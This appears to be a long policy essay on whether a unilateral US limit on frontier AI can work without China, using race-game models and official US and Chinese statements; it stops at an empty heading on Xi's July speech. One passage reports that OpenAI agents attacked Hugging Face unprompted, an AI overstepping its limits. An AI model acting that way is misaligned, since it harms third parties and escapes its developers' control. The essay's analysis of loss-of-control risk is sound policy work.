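# Whether a frontier AI safety limit can work without China

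## The argument that a limit without China binds only half the race

Most companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are American or Chinese. Researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' own executives want limits on these models because they fear that people will misuse them or lose control of them. A recurring objection in the United States is that Chinese developers would carry on, so a limit would bind only half the race and give China the lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made this argument on CNN on 13 September 2026, saying "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

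In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian calls these replies the "but China" bundle. The name fits because the replies make quite different claims. Some people mean that China will soon have the better models. Others grant that its models trail but point to its electricity supply, its engineers or its skill at putting AI to use.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

The reply is about as old as the first widely noticed proposal for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories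 did not stop quickly. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to "include all key actors", so they were not asking America to stop alone. They did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause within days, "because it will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, also reported that Schmidt thought people might be understating the risks and feared a race in which companies release systems they do not understand. Many people who later made this argument also accepted the danger but rejected the proposed remedy.

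The Future of Life Institute had already answered this objection in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Its staff wrote that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may prove uncontrollable. These answers are independent, since the first is about time and the second is about the value of winning. Neither was tested, because the companies did not pause. In *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute a year later, Aguirre (2024) said they had, if anything, sped up.

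In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made the call from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can act on their own and sometimes misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he now puts a high value on an extra year or two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needs pacing, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Johnson gave his answer on CNN the day after the essay appeared.

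Amodei concedes much of that answer, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. He and Johnson therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much of their disagreement is about how much slowing a given lead allows.

### What counts as a limit

Johnson uses the word "moratorium," which fits only some of the proposed restraints. A safety limit can be any binding restraint on frontier AI meant to reduce danger. It is one-sided if the United States adopts it and China does not. Four kinds matter for this argument, and they would set the United States back by very different amounts in a race.

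One is a cap on training or on compute, which is the computing power, mostly in specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The Future of Life Institute's staff suggested in 2023 that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, since computation was a good proxy for how powerful a model would be. A far stricter version appeared in October 2026. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a working paper in which more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers make only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

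A capability threshold works differently because it stops development based on what a model can do, regardless of what went into making it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, is an extreme example. Its signatories want a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A threshold leaves harmless progress alone, but someone has to notice when a model is approaching it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said at a forum in Hong Kong late in 2026 that even the developers of the strongest systems may get no warning before a model breaches its limits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. With a compute cap, an inspector can at least count chips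 before training begins.

Required testing is a milder limit. Amodei wants each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check during and after training whether the company follows its own safety practices. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to this, and Amodei asks governments to require it of every frontier company, which would make it a limit in the full sense.

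The last kind is a delay before release. Companies keep building at full speed but hold each finished model back longer for testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that US regulation is heading this way, and points out that a delay is not pacing, since capability inside the laboratories grows as fast as before.

Anyone who argues that a limit fails without China should say which limit they mean. A ten-year halt to training chips would let China gain ground every month it did not join, while placing an evaluator at Anthropic might let it gain almost none.

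### Four premises

Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this.

1. China will not restrain itself.
2. Chinese developers are close enough behind to overtake American ones while the limit lasts.
3. A Chinese lead would cancel or outweigh the safety that the limit had gained.
4. No agreement that would bind both countries is available.

Therefore an American safety limit would fail, and the United States should not adopt one.

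Early signs support Johnson's premise that China is unwilling to restrain itself. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, which also asked Washington to keep powerful chips out of Chinese hands. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". But Gao also said that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. The premise is therefore well supported for a general slowdown but much less so for a narrow threshold. If China chose to adopt a restraint matching an American limit, that limit would not be one-sided and the objection to it would no longer apply.

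The claim about overtaking is the one that a little arithmetic can sharpen. Suppose the American lead is *G* months and both countries were advancing at the same pace before the limit. The limit lasts *T* months and cuts American progress to a fraction *s* of that pace, while Chinese progress continues at a fraction *c* of it. Chinese developers draw level when

(*c* − *s*) × *T* = *G*.

Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts the usual American lead at around six months. If American developers stop completely and Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead is gone in six months. If American developers continue at half pace, it lasts twelve months. If Chinese progress also slows to three quarters of its former pace, because there is less American work to learn from, the lead lasts twenty-four months.

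Johnson implicitly assumes that *c* is 1, which ChinaTalk describes as the common intuition and disputes. Even if *c* is 1, the premise holds only for limits long or deep enough to use up the lead, so it doesn't apply to a requirement that barely slows anyone. People who rely on the premise also don't usually say how large a lead would satisfy them, so they can use it to justify refusing a limit however large the lead is. On a trip to Washington, Qian repeatedly heard that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

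Even if China did overtake, it would not necessarily follow that the limit had done more harm than good. That could happen in two ways. A Chinese laboratory might build the dangerous system that American laboratories had held off building, which would cancel the safety gained and leave the world running the same risk a little later. Or China might turn its lead into military or economic dominance, and that harm might outweigh the safety gained. President Trump's version of the argument, that "whoever wins AI wins", as relayed by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, is of the second kind.

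Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and finds the claim more asserted than demonstrated. Two specialists in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) lend this criticism some support. Kyle Chan says that Chinese policy aims mainly at working AI into factories, health care and government services, and much less at building a system that can do anything a human mind can. David Edelman adds that power comes from spreading AI through an economy. If they are right, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less than the word "race" suggests. But Qian reports that some Americans use the same observation to argue for protecting that lead, reasoning that if China is better at everything except the frontier, the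 United States must not lose the one advantage it has.

A government that refuses to slow down alone may still be ready to slow down together with its rival, so China's unwillingness to restrain itself does not rule out an agreement. Kumari describes the agreements that Amodei considers, which range from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through shared testing for acute risks, to a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development. Amodei thinks the last would be much harder to achieve because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, though The Free Press Journal describes their current status as unclear. A smaller agreement may therefore be available even if a broad slowdown is not.

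The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If only the first three hold, a one-sided limit fails, which is a reason to negotiate. That becomes a reason to have no limit only if the fourth holds too. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 41 per cent. The premises are not really independent, because a Chinese government determined to win would be more likely both to refuse restraint and to refuse a treaty. The combined chance would therefore be somewhat higher, but still lower than the confidence with which politicians usually state the conclusion.

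### What it would mean for a limit to work

People who ask whether a limit would "work" may mean whether it would reduce the number of disasters caused by the country's own AI systems, preserve the American lead, or slow the improvement of the best model anywhere in the world. A limit can do one of these and fail at another.

A rule requiring outside evaluators inside AI companies could make American systems safer and leave the American lead about where it was, while hardly slowing the world frontier. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for pacing. Outside evaluators at OpenAI might have caught the problem earlier, regardless of what China did.

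A delay before release could keep a dangerous capability away from criminals while defenders prepare. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents OpenAI was still evaluating. It also would not slow the growth of capability inside the laboratories.

Suppose the United States halted training completely, again with a six-month lead and an unchanged Chinese pace. By the equation above, the world frontier would stand still for six months, until Chinese developers drew level, and then move at their speed. Every later advance would arrive six months later than it otherwise would have, and the American lead would be gone. On these assumptions, a halt would not provide the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, which helps explain why he combines pacing with tighter controls on chips. Kumari reports that Amodei believes such measures could widen the American lead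 over the next three to five years.

Even if a limit on American developers made every American system safe, it would not cover Chinese models, including those used in the United States. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. In the Brookings discussion, Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to getting the recipe. Kumari cites a count in which Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American ones.

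Much of the public argument shifts from one of these results to another without notice. A campaigner says that a limit would make American laboratories less likely to cause a catastrophe, and an official replies that China would take the lead. Both can be true. The official's reply rebuts the campaigner only if a Chinese lead would cancel or outweigh the safety gained, and Johnson's sentence doesn't support that premise.

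## The theory of races: why competitors cut safety, and when they do not

Johnson's argument rests on an older idea from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two sides may both want to be careful but still take risks because each fears the other will. How much risk they take depends mainly on the size of the lead and how much each side fears the other winning.

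### Racing to the precipice

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). These letters are unrelated to those in the earlier equation about pace. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

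A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" describes enmity of at least 1. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the slogan because they fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

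Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader picks safety *s*. To win, the follower must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below, it wins and succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is therefore its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting gains the follower nothing as long as

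*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without letting the follower overtake it, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
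| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

A bigger lead makes the leader more careful, and so does a milder view of the rival. Losing a third of the lead raises the chance of disaster from 40 per cent (second row) to 60 per cent (last row). These percentages show the direction of each effect but are not forecasts, since nobody has measured a lead or enmity on these scales.

In the second row, the follower stays just behind with a safety of 0.3 and would win if the leader were any more careful. The leader is therefore safer than the follower by exactly 0.3, the size of its lead. This result is close to Amodei's remark that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

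Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a law that fixes the leader's safety level, but one is easy to add to their model. With the lead still at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without the law. If the law requires 0.8, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.5. It prefers that to the expected payoff of 0.4 if the leader wins, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If the law requires complete safety, the follower still overtakes, but it can win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to 30 per cent.

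China overtakes in both cases, as Johnson predicts, yet the stricter law leaves the world safer than no law. An American government with this much enmity would still reject it, because its expected payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.35. The result also depends on China using its extra room to take precautions, and a Chinese government that wanted a lead of its own might use it to move faster.

### What the racers know about each other

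Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The race was always safest when teams knew nobody's capability. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster in that case and 67 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. A team has more reason to cut precautions when it knows a rival is right behind it than when it can only guess.

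Adding teams usually makes things worse too. With five teams instead of two, those figures become 80 and 83 per cent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask the same question about states and reach a less gloomy answer about information. States that learn about a rival's capability may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and cut safety to win. The first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge of everyone's capability is less risky than private knowledge, unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory.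 They also note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. An American official who thinks China is one month behind will accept risks that would look foolish if the gap were twelve months, so it matters a good deal that the lead is measured accurately.

In the 2013 model everyone chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds off until it has caught up. A state that is hostile and fairly close behind may deploy a version it doesn't fully understand, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if the state catches up, because it no longer needs to take that risk.

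This complicates the common American advice to get further ahead before slowing down. A wider lead is reassuring if it leaves China too far back to compete, but less so if it leaves China close enough to gamble. Stafford and his co-authors also warn that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may then decide to use its riskiest versions, which they had been avoiding. Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about safety research that one country does alone. They argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI, so a country that solves the problem has every reason to share the solution, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two views are compatible if the shared solution is complete, because the warning applies to partial fixes.

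### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say that America cannot stop because China won't are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this reasoning, which it finds in the saying "if we don't build it, they will." The main alternative is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each side then does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races.

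A belief about the danger of AI is enough to turn one game into the other. Suppose each government values a safe victory at 1, a world in which nobody races at 0.8, and either a disaster or a rival's victory at 0. Any project that reaches the goal goes out of control with probability *p*, and two racing countries are equally likely to get there first. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

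If both governments believe that *p* is 10 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0.9 |
| **US races** | 0.9, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 |

If they believe that *p* is 40 per cent, they are in a stag hunt:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0.6 |
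| **US races** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If China shows restraint, racing alone is worth 0.9 in the first table and 0.6 in the second, where restraint is worth more. Restraint becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds 20 per cent, which equals the difference in value between a safe victory and a world without a race. Someone who expects enormous benefits from advanced AI will think that difference is larger, and so will prefer restraint only if they believe the danger is much greater.

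Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. They start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its owner if it got out of control. It could give its owner a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which would also make it hardest to control. A rival that saw the system being built might attack first. Even a system that stayed under control could give the few people who ran it power over their own country, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy. *p* can include all these dangers.

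A state that cares only about survival is no better off winning a race safely than if there had been no race. The gap in the tables is then zero, so any real danger produces a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* relies heavily on the assumption that states care only about survival, which is open to doubt because many Americans who talk about winning also want prosperity and influence. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally, and their argument covers only the race to superintelligence.

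They also give an example in which a frightened state races anyway. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If a treaty with inspections cut the second figure to 5 per cent, the United States would stop, even if it were no more afraid of losing control than before.

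The values in the second table determine how much trust is needed. If America believes that China will restrain itself with probability *r*, restraint is worth 0.8*r* and racing is worth 0.3 + 0.3*r*, so America should restrain itself if *r* is above 60 per cent. If both governments put *p* at 60 per cent, that threshold drops to one third. Katzke and Futerman make the same point without these numbers, and conclude that an agreement can hold without perfect inspections.

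If the race is a stag hunt, the countries have a reason to negotiate, but that does not justify a one-sided limit. In both tables, a country that restrains itself while the other races gets 0.

### When a leader would pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out conditions under which a self-interested leader would pause even if its rival didn't. Their preprint models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A racing state has a safety of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state has a safety of 1 and loses 0.15 of capability relative to a racer. The leader's chance of winning, if both sides do the same thing, is

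*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a short lead is nearly decisive.

The important change from 2013 is that the harm from losing control, *C*, can now be greater than 1, the value of a safe victory. The table shows the results of the formulas in the paper's appendix when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

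| Stable outcome | No lead | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

In the third row, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", only the leader limits itself, and it does so out of self-interest. Pausing takes 0.15 off its lead of 0.2, so it stays ahead, but its chance of winning drops from 88 to 62 per cent. The chance of catastrophe also drops, from 15 per cent to about 6, because catastrophe now happens only if the follower wins and then loses control. The follower races because the leader's pause gives it a real chance of winning.

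The right-hand column also supports those who want a lead before slowing down. With a lead of 0.2, both sides pause once *C* passes 3.6, without needing to trust each other. Without a lead, *C* has to reach 8.9 before either side would pause regardless of what the other does.

I would not lean on the 6 per cent, since the follower in this model can't cut its precautions below 0.85.

With *C* at 1.4, a follower that could choose freely would go down to about 0.79, and the chance of catastrophe would then be about 11 per cent, still an improvement on 15 per cent but a smaller one. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so pausing resembles running a very careful project more than halting.

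Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. But whether the follower races depends on how China sees the cost, and they offer little evidence about that. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition that the model is meant to assess.

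Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have built related models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model and includes the returns that states earn on their investment before anyone reaches the goal, according to Roussel and colleagues. Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

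### Testing the assumptions

Several American companies are racing each other, but most of these models treat the United States and China as single players. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which may well be another American company. Suppose that two American companies are 0.05 apart, the best Chinese developer is 0.3 behind the leader, and enmity is 0.5 between all of them. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.1 because of its American rival. A law binding every American developer could raise that to 0.6 before China had any reason to undercut it. The "half the race" objection overlooks how much good a one-sided limit can do by stopping American companies from racing each other.

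Governments are not single-minded either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a policy that serves the country better over decades.

Another assumption in the models is that the race ends once someone wins. If AI instead spreads gradually through factories and offices, as the specialists at Brookings expect, there may be no moment at which anyone wins, and a country that falls behind can catch up later. That weakens the case for cutting safety, and also the hope that an American victory would end the danger, because a defeated rival might still build its own superintelligence and lose control of it. Roussel and colleagues list this possibility among the things their model leaves out.

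The case for pausing also depends on how much of the prize goes to the winner. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive military advantage would require both a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 pauses alone at a *C* of 1.4. Letting the loser keep 30 per cent of the value of a safe victory lowers that point to about 0.65, and the follower joins the pause at 2.2 instead of 3.6. Someone who doubts that the winner takes everything should therefore be more willing to accept a limit, even if they fear AI no more than others do.

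Finally, the follower's speed in these models does not depend on the leader's. If Chinese developers gain part of their speed from American work, an American pause slows them too. If the follower loses half as much speed as the leader gives up, a pausing leader with the same lead of 0.2 has a 78 per cent chance of winning instead of 62. Espionage is an extreme form of this dependence, and Katzke and Futerman use it to argue against racing. If China can steal the results of an American project, racing gives the United States little advantage, and if it can't, China may feel driven to attack.

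### Does talk of a race help create one?

Enmity and trust depend partly on perception, so politicians and executives can change them by what they say. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this account, some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation.

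Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. An American commission urged Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI. Yet even Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do in a race. Rendall and colleagues still worry that China may feel compelled to join a race if people come to believe that one is under way.

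The models show how that could happen without any change in technology. With a lead of 0.3 in the 2013 model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety, from 0.6 to 0.3. In the stag hunt with *p* at 40 per cent, a Chinese government would hold back if it were 70 per cent sure of American restraint, but race if it were 50 per cent sure. An American official who declares that the United States will never slow down lowers China's confidence in that restraint.

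Others reply that the rivalry would exist whatever anyone called it. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes the contest over AI as part of a broader strategic competition between the United States and China, and predicts that it will intensify. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of great-power conflict whom Rendall and colleagues also quote, places AI at the forefront of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning a struggle that arises when a rising power threatens an established one. The American Enterprise Institute argued against a one-sided moratorium by pointing to Chinese ambition. The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

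Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" is hard to reconcile with the Alibaba plan, although the plan is a company's and not a government's. His critics mostly show that the two countries are rivals, but rivals can be in a stag hunt. To cooperate in that game, both need to fear the technology enough, and each needs some reason to believe that the other will hold back.

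## What US and Chinese officials say about slowing down

In a stag hunt, each government needs some reason to think the other will hold back, and much of its evidence comes from public statements. Johnson assumes that China would not hold back. In September 2026, Chinese officials attacked an American executive's terms for slowing down, but they did not reject a limit binding both countries. President Trump had dismissed the idea of a slowdown one day before China's Foreign Ministry first commented on it.

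### Trump's case for racing

Trump told Fox News that China "doesn't have guardrails" and that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

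He also suggested that winning would help the country deal with the risks. Winning may help against an enemy's misuse of AI, but building a system first doesn't make a country any safer if it loses control of that system.

On 14 September President Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post, printed in full in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleases only China. According to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026), this was his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days. Later that month he telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that fears of AI taking over were "a hoax" (Financial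 Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

Trump's tone changed after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Ross Douthat interviewed him for CBS three days later, on 6 November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). In the interview, broadcast on 8 November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* describes him as open to working with Democrats on safeguards but leaves it unclear how far he would go. When Douthat asked what he would most like to do with a Democratic majority, Trump named immigration.

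In the same interview, Trump put China "one year behind us", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), a blog's account of the broadcast. If he is right, very few limits would put the United States in the deep second position he fears. By the equation given earlier, if China kept its full pace, a complete American halt would use up the lead in twelve months and leave the United States six months behind after eighteen. If American developers continued at half pace, falling six months behind would take three years. A requirement to test models before release would barely reduce the lead.

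### Other voices in Washington

Johnson's position is less absolute than his line about a moratorium suggests. The Associated Press quotes him on 13 September accepting the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", provided the United States keeps its edge. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by Sputnik, reports that later in September he again ruled out a moratorium and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. These positions are compatible only if the guardrails are voluntary, and voluntary guardrails are not limits.

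Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same month that AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

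In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other countries that working with authoritarian regimes on AI would tie them to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure, and that such partnerships would never benefit them in the long run. Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*, a Slovak report, says that he apparently meant China. Vance was talking about technology partnerships, not safety limits, but an administration that took his warning literally would see little value in a shared limit either. By the autumn of 2026, though, the administration had agreed to a dialogue with Beijing about AI risks.

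Some American politicians want more than this. The Associated Press reported in September that members of Congress had raised alarms about the pace of AI development, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, thought Trump would want to hear from them. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety. In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) points to a draft House bill called the "Great American AI Act" and to several state laws. All broadly follow the approach he favours, which is to review models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

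### Limits that the administration already imposes

Trump's officials already restrain frontier models, but case by case. MacCarthy describes a de facto licensing system in which they use export controls to decide which American models the public may use, which go only to approved users and which stay off the market. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. In the CBS interview, Trump said the Justice Department had told somebody in AI to "get ready to go to jail", and he agreed when Douthat asked whether this was the leader of a major company. He didn't name the person, so the story is hard to check.

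A ban on releasing a model binds only American developers, so it is a one-sided limit if its purpose is to reduce danger. According to MacCarthy, officials acted partly because they suspected that people in China could access advanced American models and use them against US critical infrastructure. The administration has therefore used rivalry with China as a reason both for and against restricting American models.

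These restrictions depend heavily on the judgement of a few people. According to Yeni Şafak, the administration barred Anthropic from government work as a security risk, and a federal judge later ruled the ban illegal. No statute sets out what the United States would do about the next dangerous model, so Chinese officials cannot look to the law to find out.

### What Beijing said in September

On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, first took a question about the calls to slow down. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his reply that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the reporter had asked about both the slowdown calls and Amodei's claim that Chinese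 AI threatens American security. Guo answered the part about the threat. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to the framing and took no position on any specific way of pacing AI development.

Guo was milder the next day, when another reporter asked about the slowdown calls and how China assesses the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's rapid development makes it all the more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) adds that he had "noted" the American remarks, neither accepting nor rejecting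 them.

Guo wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which a government could use to put off any deal with Washington, since agreement among all countries takes a long time. But when a reporter asked him on 28 September whether the new dialogue with the United States marked a change of position, he called such talks "an important pathway", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

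More senior officials have said similar things. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called in an article for building the system for preventing and managing AI security risks faster. On 19 November, Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's dangers and ensure that it always remains under human control (Global Times 2026, citing Xinhua).

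None of this commits China to slowing down. Guo spoke of safeguards and calibrating regulation, and a government can do both while its companies train models as fast as they can. Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount is the most direct Chinese statement on pace, but he sits on an advisory committee and cannot commit the government.

### Xi's speech in July

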